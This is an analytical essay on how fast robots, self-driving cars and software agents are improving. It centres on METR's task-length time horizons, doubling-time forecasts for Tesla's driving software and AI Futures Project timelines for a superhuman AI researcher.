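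Later progress was mainly in adapting to new places, but even with 50,000 hours of human video, Open-HumanWAM's robots failed about a quarter of the time in new scenes. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cited Stanford University's AI Index as showing that robots still failed at roughly 88% of household tasks. This is consistent with the 95% success rate for folding T-shirts, because companies choose and practise the tasks in their demonstrations, while a broad list includes many that robots have barely learned.

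The pace has also surprised the designer of the robot challenges. He told Scientific American that he had chosen tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter because he thought they would require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots did them using only cameras, after more demonstrations, and he said he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. However, their success rate across the challenge tasks averaged about 52%, so they could not yet do the tasks reliably.

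### Will robots take longer than cars did?

Waymo took 11 years to go from starting its project to running a public driverless service in one city. People disagree about whether general-purpose robots will take more or less time.

Those who expect robots to take longer than self-driving cars point first to the variety of tasks. Driving is one task with many situations, and the controls are always the same. A household robot has to cook, clean, fold and carry, and each task involves different objects and movements. Homes also differ more than roads and have no common markings or rules. The low exponents for unfamiliar tasks support this argument.

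Touch is another difficulty. A car has to avoid contact, while a robot hand has to make contact with the right force and adjust when something slips or bends. The key-turning result weakens this argument because cameras were enough to perform the task, though they may not be enough to perform it 99% of the time.

Robots also have less data than self-driving cars. Generalist's 270,000 hours are comparable to the 447,000 hours of driving in Waymo's scaling study, but Tesla has far more. It claimed to have 1.6 billion miles of data by 2024, which is about 50 million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. Tesla's customers produced this data through ordinary driving, while a robot company usually has to pay someone to give each demonstration. At 2,000 working hours a year, 50 million hours of demonstrations would take 25,000 people a year. Sartor and Thompson note that data collected this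 way grows only in proportion to the hours people work.

People who expect robots to advance faster have a good argument about data. Human video is cheap, and working robots can record themselves, as cars do. Robotics companies can also start from vision and language models that didn't exist when Waymo began. One model can learn from several kinds of robot, so companies don't have to start over with each new machine.

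Their strongest argument is that most robot failures do little harm. Human drivers go about 265,000 miles between injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates, and a driverless car has to do at least as well before it can carry passengers. A laundry, however, can use a robot that spoils one towel in 100. Robots can also practice tasks in which failure does little harm. HIL-SERL's robots failed repeatedly while they learned, but a car can't learn by crashing on public roads. The advantage disappears in tasks where a mistake can start a fire or injure someone, such as cooking or lifting a person out of bed.

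How much more training robots need to become reliable depends heavily on how they learn. Going from 52% success, the average on the challenge tasks, to 99% means cutting the failure rate by a factor of 48. With the average exponent for familiar tasks, 0.389, that would take about 21,000 times as much data. If the data were varied enough to raise the exponent to 0.5, it would take about 2,300 times as much. HIL-SERL, which practices on the real robot, started with a handful of demonstrations and after an hour and a half could fit a memory card 100 times in a row.

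Practice therefore looks like the quickest way to make a robot reliable at one job. It currently requires a person to supervise the robot and a way to detect success for each task, which a factory can provide much more easily than a household. Robots for single, repetitive jobs are already at work in warehouses and laundries, and they will probably spread faster than driverless cars did. A robot that can do most chores in any home will probably take longer than Waymo's 11 years in Phoenix, unless learning one chore starts to make the next much easier to learn. Such a robot is also a more ambitious goal, closer to a car that can drive anywhere, and no company has achieved either.

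## Progress in software agents, measured by task length

Software agents have improved much faster than self-driving cars or robots, at least on tasks that a program can score automatically. Researchers track this progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Agents are usually several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

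### How to measure a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, introduced the measure. It uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and a task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. The researchers estimate the length of any task that nobody has completed under timed conditions.

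Each AI agent then attempts every task six to eight times, and the researchers fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 0.6, that is about a tenth of h.

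Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. A manager who needs an 80% success rate can therefore delegate only much shorter tasks than one who accepts 50%.

### From minutes to hours

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. It has grown faster since 2024, but how much faster depends on the choice of tasks. In early 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

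| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it grows 3.6-fold a year, and if it doubles every 89 days, it grows 17-fold. The revised tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

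The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the long-run trend.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
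| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |

These figures date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. The intervals are wide because few tasks have the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that the original collection had only 14 tasks in that range.

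It is also hard to tell whether the growth is exponential or faster. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the revised data and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. A commenter argued in reply that the data from 2019 onwards favour an exponential or something slightly faster. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow again once this training takes up a sizeable share of all compute, because spending on it can't then keep growing so much faster than the total.

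### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

Researchers need tasks that an agent fails and tasks that it completes to estimate its 50% horizon. The revised collection has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and people have completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions. Once an agent completes most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends largely on a few results and the choice of curve.

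Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions or solutions were public, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of public tasks that the model did very well on. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizon by up to 35%. The estimated lengths of the longest tasks are also probably too high, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated its length. Correcting for that might lower the horizon by another 30%, although the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

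In May 2026 METR added a measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had tested an early version of the model, which Barry, a METR researcher, describes as notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April. METR's log lists no later additions.

Most horizons that people quote for newer models are therefore conversions from other scores. *Over eight months of progress in two* used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It converted Mythos Preview's gain on the index into 2.86 doublings and applied them to Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours to get 87 hours. This assumes that the old relation between the index and task length still holds at lengths where there are no tasks to test it.

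### Comparing software with driving

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared progress in software with progress in other domains, using nine existing benchmarks and some driving data. Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in programming, mathematics contests and science questions, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, putting them about two years behind, but they grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving software doubled about every 20 months.

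To calculate the driving figure, the researchers took the average distance between disengagements from the volunteer tracker, leaving out versions with few logged miles. They weighted city and highway miles equally and converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. Driving for an hour without a disengagement counted as success at an hour-long task. They then multiplied the average time between disengagements by ln 2, or 0.693, which gives the time by which half of all drives fail if the failure rate is constant.

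The same method converts the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement for version 14 into 49 hours between failures and a 50% horizon of 34 hours. By this measure, Tesla's cars were ahead of Opus 4.6, although they had improved more slowly. A growth rate therefore doesn't show which technology is more advanced or closer to being good enough for its job.

The 20-month figure is also out of date because it predates version 14. M in the tracker doubled about every eight months between August 2024 and June 2026. METR adds that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but didn't publish the data needed for the comparison.

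None of the domains showed growth clearly slower than exponential, but this is weaker evidence for a general law than it seems. For many benchmarks the researchers had only an overall score, so they had to assume how steeply success fell with task length. People may also build benchmarks mostly where they expect progress soon, which would leave out fields with little progress. Task length isn't always a useful measure of difficulty. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, and on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether a model could do it.

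Horizons are much shorter for physical tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

Ord explains the fall in success on longer tasks with a constant failure rate. If an agent has to get every step of a task right, each extra minute the task would take a human adds the same risk of failure. Under this model, an agent's 50% horizon determines all its other horizons. The 80% horizon is about a third of it, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon one-seventieth. If every horizon doubles every seven months, agents will complete tasks of a given length 99% of the time about four years after they first complete them half the time. With a doubling time of 89 days, the delay is about 18 months.

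The table compares this model with METR's fitted curve for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, using β = 0.6, the value that Opus 4.6's two horizons imply.

| Length of task | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |

Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. It did much worse for Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's original horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Ord's model would predict 93 minutes at 80%.

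Part of this mismatch comes from a few failures on very easy tasks, which make the fitted curve too shallow. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours. The 80% horizon was then again about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks provide a stronger test. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task carried the same risk of failure per minute, GPT-5's chance of success would range from 63% on the shortest of these tasks to 40% on the longest. It would then succeed in all six attempts on at most 6% of the tasks and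 fail in all six on at most 5%.

Tasks of the same length therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. Ord points out that his explanation could still hold within each task, because a mix of tasks with different constant failure rates looks like a falling rate. Gus Hamilton later fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change with task length, and found that it declined for every model. Ord accepted this result, but it doesn't show whether the risk falls as an agent works through a single task, because differences between tasks could produce the whole decline.

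These differences between tasks limit how much an agent can gain by trying again. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success to 75%. If it instead always solved a third of tasks, never solved another third and solved the rest half the time, a second attempt would raise that chance to only 58%, and no number of attempts would raise it above 67% without a better agent.

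The same uncertainty makes high-reliability horizons mostly guesswork. Two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of about 20. METR estimates that measuring this horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with under 1% of them faulty.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provides the best evidence that AI tools have begun to speed up the development of better ones. The researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to training data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

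On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

TheZvi, a newsletter that quotes the study at length, notes that results from the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Adding the unreleased internal models makes that explanation hard to defend.

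Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% task-length horizon. At 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for the best models, the horizon doubles about every four months. A 1.9-fold increase in that rate would shorten the doubling time to about two and a quarter months. This is only a rough estimate, because the company's index and Epoch's may not be interchangeable.

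The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. But Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and individual speedups don't show how much faster the whole company works. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

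The acceleration may have other explanations. Naam argues that much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs explained much of it. METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years before.

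OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year. Anthropic's acceleration is well supported, but it can't yet be generalized to the whole industry.

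### What agents do in real work

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own researchers gave to agents. He estimates that the 80% horizon is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Converting the companies' ECI scores into METR's measure gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend.

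The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale and draw the type of curve METR uses through the two points for each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% result is much less certain because it requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes, but it agrees with Naam's. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones.

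METR had already given reasons to expect a large gap. Its task lengths measure how long a task takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, while OpenAI's researchers know their code well. Naam reports that this difference in familiarity alone could make a task up to ten times as long on METR's scale, which would leave a gap of three- to fourfold. Messier work and stricter standards could explain much of the rest. METR's *Notes* describes a test in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic checks.

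Neither explanation accounts for slower growth, since a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, but a change in the tasks could. According to the Russian report, OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. The figures understate progress if the researchers delegated vaguer and harder work in October than in March, and overstate it if they learned to pick suitable tasks. Seven months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which happened.

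Naam's evidence is the better guide to how much unsupervised work an agent can do now, because it comes from real assignments. His case for slower growth is plausible but weaker. It is also compatible with METR's study of Anthropic, which measured progress on well-specified tasks, because agents can improve very quickly where a program can check the answer and more slowly where a person has to judge it.

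### Why software improves faster than driving

Comparing a doubling time of three months for software with 20 months for driving exaggerates the difference. Software's doubling time is about five months when measured on real work at OpenAI instead of a benchmark. Driving's is about eight months when calculated from the recent tracker data instead of the older series. Both estimates are rough, but software still improves faster.

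One reason is that trials are quick and failures do little harm. A full evaluation by METR takes about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day but usually take a week or two because of setbacks. Developers can run many copies of an agent at once, and a failed attempt at a programming task uses only some compute. A car on the road gains experience only in real time, and a failure can injure someone. Simulation narrows the gap, but a simulated street only approximates a real one, whereas a software agent can practise on the same kind of code it will later work with.

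Agents also improve faster on tasks that can be checked quickly. METR notes that any task a program can grade can also serve as practice for reinforcement learning. This practice leads to real progress, but it also makes benchmark scores rise faster than ability in ungraded work. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain which tasks agents do well, though. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, even though code is easier to test automatically than a message. The two kinds of task may differ in length, which would affect the comparison.

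Software agents become useful much earlier than self-driving cars because they can be less reliable. An agent that completes a day's work half the time is already worth using if someone can check the result in a few minutes, but a car with that success rate is not. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have one injury crash every 265,000 miles. At 30 miles per hour, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work.

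In METR's original data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, so a lower target success rate doesn't by itself shorten the doubling time. But it does keep failures common enough to learn from. By the earlier calculation, detecting a doubling of M takes about 19 times the old M. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, that is roughly 330 hours of human work, which many copies could attempt in parallel. For a car that has reached the human rate of injury crashes, it is 5 million miles.

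Software will lose some of this advantage as people give agents work in which mistakes are serious or hard to notice. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent is at least 98% reliable. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon is that reliable only on tasks that take a person about 20 minutes or less. The fitted curves put the limit at about a minute.

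## How forecasts depend on the assumed growth rate

A doubling time becomes a forecast once someone chooses a target. If performance keeps doubling every D months, the time needed to reach the target is

T = D × log₂(target / current level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Going from 100 miles between failures to 1,600 takes four doublings, or four years if each takes a year.

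Each factor-of-two error in the estimate of the current level shifts the forecast date by one doubling time, however distant the target is. An error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets because it applies to every remaining doubling. For example, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's model o1, which is eight doublings short of a month of full-time work (167 hours). At 218 days per doubling, reaching a month would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would take seven months longer, whereas a true doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

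METR considered its 2025 forecast fairly robust to measurement error, since even a tenfold error in the horizons would move the date by only about two years. It mattered more which years the trend was fitted to, as using 2024 and 2025 alone brought the date for month-long tasks forward by about 2.5 years.

### When could Tesla's cars drive unsupervised?

Roth used the volunteer tracker to forecast when Tesla's cars would be reliable enough to drive without supervision. The target was 48,000 miles per critical disengagement, Roth's estimate of what Waymo had achieved when it removed its safety drivers. Reaching that target from the June 2026 figure of 1,950 miles would require a 24.6-fold improvement, or 4.6 doublings.

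| Doubling time | Basis | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Optimistic assumption | Late 2028 |
| 8 months | Tracker, August 2024 to June 2026 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.97 years | Roth's fit | End of 2030 |
| 20 months | METR's estimate from 2025 | Early 2034 |
| 28 months | Tracker, early 2022 to August 2024 | 2037 |

Every row has the same starting point and target, so the spread of more than eight years comes entirely from the doubling time. Four of the five rates come from the same volunteers' records.

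If Tesla's claim of a 25-fold improvement for version 15 held on the tracker's measure, M would have reached about 48,750 miles in November 2026, four years ahead of Roth's forecast. An exponential curve fitted to past releases can't predict or rule out a jump that large.

### What six points can support

METR's estimate of 20 months and Roth's of 0.97 years differ mainly because METR made its estimate before version 14. The methods differ too, but a straight line through Roth's first four points, all from before version 14, gives almost the same estimate as METR's. The table shows this fit and three others to Roth's points on a logarithmic scale.

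| Points | Weights | Doubling time | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | Equal | 21 months | 2037 |
| All six | Equal | 14 months | Early 2032 |
| All six | Roth's | 12 months | End of 2030 |
| All but the last | Roth's | 15 months | Late 2032 |

In Roth's fit, each point has twice the weight of the one before. The last point therefore has 51% of the weight, and the last two, both from version 14, have 76%. Removing the last point moves the forecast date almost two years later. That point is also one of the least reliable, because it averages all of version 14, including the unusually good early drives, and so overlaps with the point before it.

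Roth mentions 93 minor versions and a close fit to the data, but the projection uses only these six points. They show that M has grown about 15-fold in four years, mostly recently. They can't show whether M is growing steadily or Tesla made one or two large jumps that it may not repeat.

Roth gives a 90% range of 2030 to 2033 for reaching the target, and says the interval around the curve spans roughly a factor of 100 by 2032. These statements are inconsistent, because the edges of an interval that wide would cross the target in about 2029 and 2036. Repeating the calculation with Roth's published data and code gives an interval spanning a factor of about 17 in 2032, which fits the 2030 to 2033 range.

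Even the wider range would leave out much of the uncertainty, because it depends on growth staying exponential and on the dates of all six points being correct, and at least two of those dates are wrong. The fit implies a doubling time between 9 and 17 months, but the tracker's two long stretches had doubling times of 28 and 8 months, both outside that range.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

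Roth's target is also uncertain. Roth took Waymo's figure of about 30,000 city miles between disengagements and divided it by the share of tracker miles driven in cities, about 62%. This conversion assumes that highway driving never causes a critical disengagement. Comparing city driving directly avoids that assumption. Tesla's version 14.3 averaged 853 city miles between disengagements, so it needs a 35-fold improvement, or 5.1 doublings, to match Waymo. This adds about six months to the forecast.

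Waymo reported 13,219 miles per disengagement in California for 2019, the year before it opened its driverless service in Phoenix. If that were the city target, Tesla would need 1.2 fewer doublings, and the forecast date would be earlier. Neither year's Waymo figure is strictly comparable with the tracker's, because Waymo's professional test drivers and Tesla's volunteers took over for different reasons.

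A target based on crashes would be more meaningful, but it requires knowing what share of critical disengagements would have ended in a crash without supervision, which nobody has measured. Suppose one in 100 of Tesla's critical disengagements would have become an injury crash. At M = 1,950, an unsupervised car would then have an injury crash every 195,000 miles. At Roth's pace, it would take five more months to match the human rate on Waymo's streets, which is one every 265,000 miles. If the share were one in five, the car would have an injury crash every 9,750 miles and would need another 4.6 years to match the human rate.

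The date also depends on where the car drives. It would reach Roth's target in 2030 in Texas (2,524 miles per critical disengagement), 2033 in California and 2035 in Oregon (80 miles). These dates assume that M doubles equally fast in every state, but Oregon's low figure may come from difficult conditions that also slow improvement.

Regulators face the same choice of target. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study by Kalra and Groves, compared allowing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Going from 10% to 75% safer means cutting failures from 90% of the human rate to 25%, which takes 1.8 doublings of M. Reaching 90% safer takes 3.2 doublings. If M doubled every 14 months, as Waymo's distance between disengagements did from 2015 to 2019, the wait would be about two years for the 75% target and four years for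 the 90% target. If M doubled every four years, as Waymo's recent injury-crash figures suggest, the waits would be about seven and 13 years. How much harm waiting does therefore depends heavily on a growth rate that regulators can't know in advance.

### METR's sensitivity tests

For software agents, the table takes the effect of each METR sensitivity test on Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and converts it into a delay, using the recent doubling time of 89 days.

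| Change in method | Effect on the 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out public tasks | 40% lower | 2 months |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2 months |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | 1.5 months, possibly 0 to 4 |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower | Under 1 month |

The errors in task lengths are large. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. But even if the horizon were 60% shorter, the forecast date would be only about four months later, because agents are improving so quickly.

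The choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any row in the table. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 11 months. For distant targets, the doubling time matters even more. Going from 12 hours to a month of work takes 11 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and two years if it doubles every 196 days, the long-run average. Reaching 125 years of work from the same starting point, a level some forecasters associate with fully automated programming, takes 3.5 years at the faster rate and 7.7 at the slower.

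The definition of success can shift the level by more than METR's tests did. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimated the 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task, allowing for some tasks being much harder than others of the same length, and got about a tenth of the horizon for a task of typical difficulty. This delayed the forecast for month-long tasks by 11 to 20 months, depending on the growth curve. But a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's own, so it is unclear whether the correction should shorten or lengthen the horizon.

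Defining the time horizon differently can also change its growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the people who attempted the same tasks, since people also failed more often on longer ones. It defines the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than those people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Part of the difference comes from the definition, because the horizon becomes infinite once a model beats people at every length and so has to rise steeply as models approach that point.

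### Growth that speeds up

The formula for T assumes a constant doubling time. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years, drew on a model in which the time horizon's doubling time could shrink. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, suggested in reply to METR that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. He and a colleague calculated that this would lead to human-level AI in 2028.

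If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.9, infinitely many doublings take a total of 10D months. The table assumes a starting horizon of 12 hours and a first doubling that takes four months.

| Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 20% shorter |
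|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 15 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| 125 years of work | 57 months | 31 months | 19 months |
| Tasks of any length | Never | 40 months | 20 months |

The choice of curve hardly changes the forecast date for month-long tasks but largely determines the date for the most distant targets. A curve that reaches an infinite horizon in finite time also makes the starting level almost irrelevant to those targets. An agent that starts with a horizon of one minute and the same four-month doubling time would also reach an infinite horizon in 40 months. In a 2025 critique of the *AI 2027* forecast, the blogger titotal argued that neither theory nor data justified this kind of curve.

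Kokotajlo argued that the growth would be faster than exponential because an AI able to do ten-year projects reliably would already have whatever skills long projects require. It would probably not need four more doublings, and perhaps two more years, to manage 160-year projects. He also argued that an AI at least as good as people at everything has no upper limit on task length, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. A commenter objected that task length loses its meaning for very hard problems. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most people who tried would never have succeeded, so calling it "a seven-year task" understates its difficulty.

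METR accepts that the horizon will probably grow faster than exponentially at some point, but says the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has little data on how much faster. The project's forecasts are very sensitive to that number. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, said he and his colleagues left faster-than-exponential growth out of their original paper because nobody could say whether each doubling should be 10% or 20% shorter than the one before.

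Later data did not settle which growth curve to assume. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted different curves to METR's results. Constant exponential growth reached month-long tasks in September 2028 and 125-year tasks in July 2032, while an accelerating curve reached them in November 2027 and December 2029. A third curve, which levels off, fitted the past data equally well but almost never reached either target.

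### The AI Futures Project's later forecasts

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project turned to a measure that depends less on the shape of the curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools. For their simplest model, they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, where uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

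Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Estimate changed | Target reached |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.04 now, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
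| Uplift of 4 now, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from the same company's surveys | November 2027 |
| Target of 32, from the group's full model | September 2028 |

The new measure avoids much of the argument about the shape of the curve, but it depends unusually heavily on how much AI helps programmers today, because subtracting one from the uplift magnifies small differences. An uplift of 1.04 leaves only 0.04, which is 4.6 doublings below 1. Today's uplift is also hard to measure. METR's study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but probably underestimated it because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

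Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in August it moved to November 2027. Halstead's median in August was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, although all three used the same model.

In November the group shortened its forecasts again, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

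All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world. The forecasters' methods give a range of dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
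| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Rising uplift for each point on the ECI capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by employees | Mid-2028 |

Several of the methods use recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group's estimated speedup of 1.7 also depends on METR's uncertain estimates of the overall acceleration and how much of it is due to AI. The earliest date is the least convincing because the model had treated such a speedup as very unlikely. The simulations that match it therefore tend to have extreme settings, and the group has not yet worked out which of its assumptions were wrong. When the group also required the simulations to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

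*Quickly, There's No Time*, from the newsletter TheZvi, agrees that the evidence favours earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It notes that small changes in acceleration can shift the date a lot. Still, the direction of the group's error is informative. In August the group estimated that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in November its estimate of the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

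### How past forecasts turned out

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets and lost them. At the deadline, Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified. Christiano had given the outcome a 60% chance, and later thought 30–40% would have been reasonable on the same evidence.

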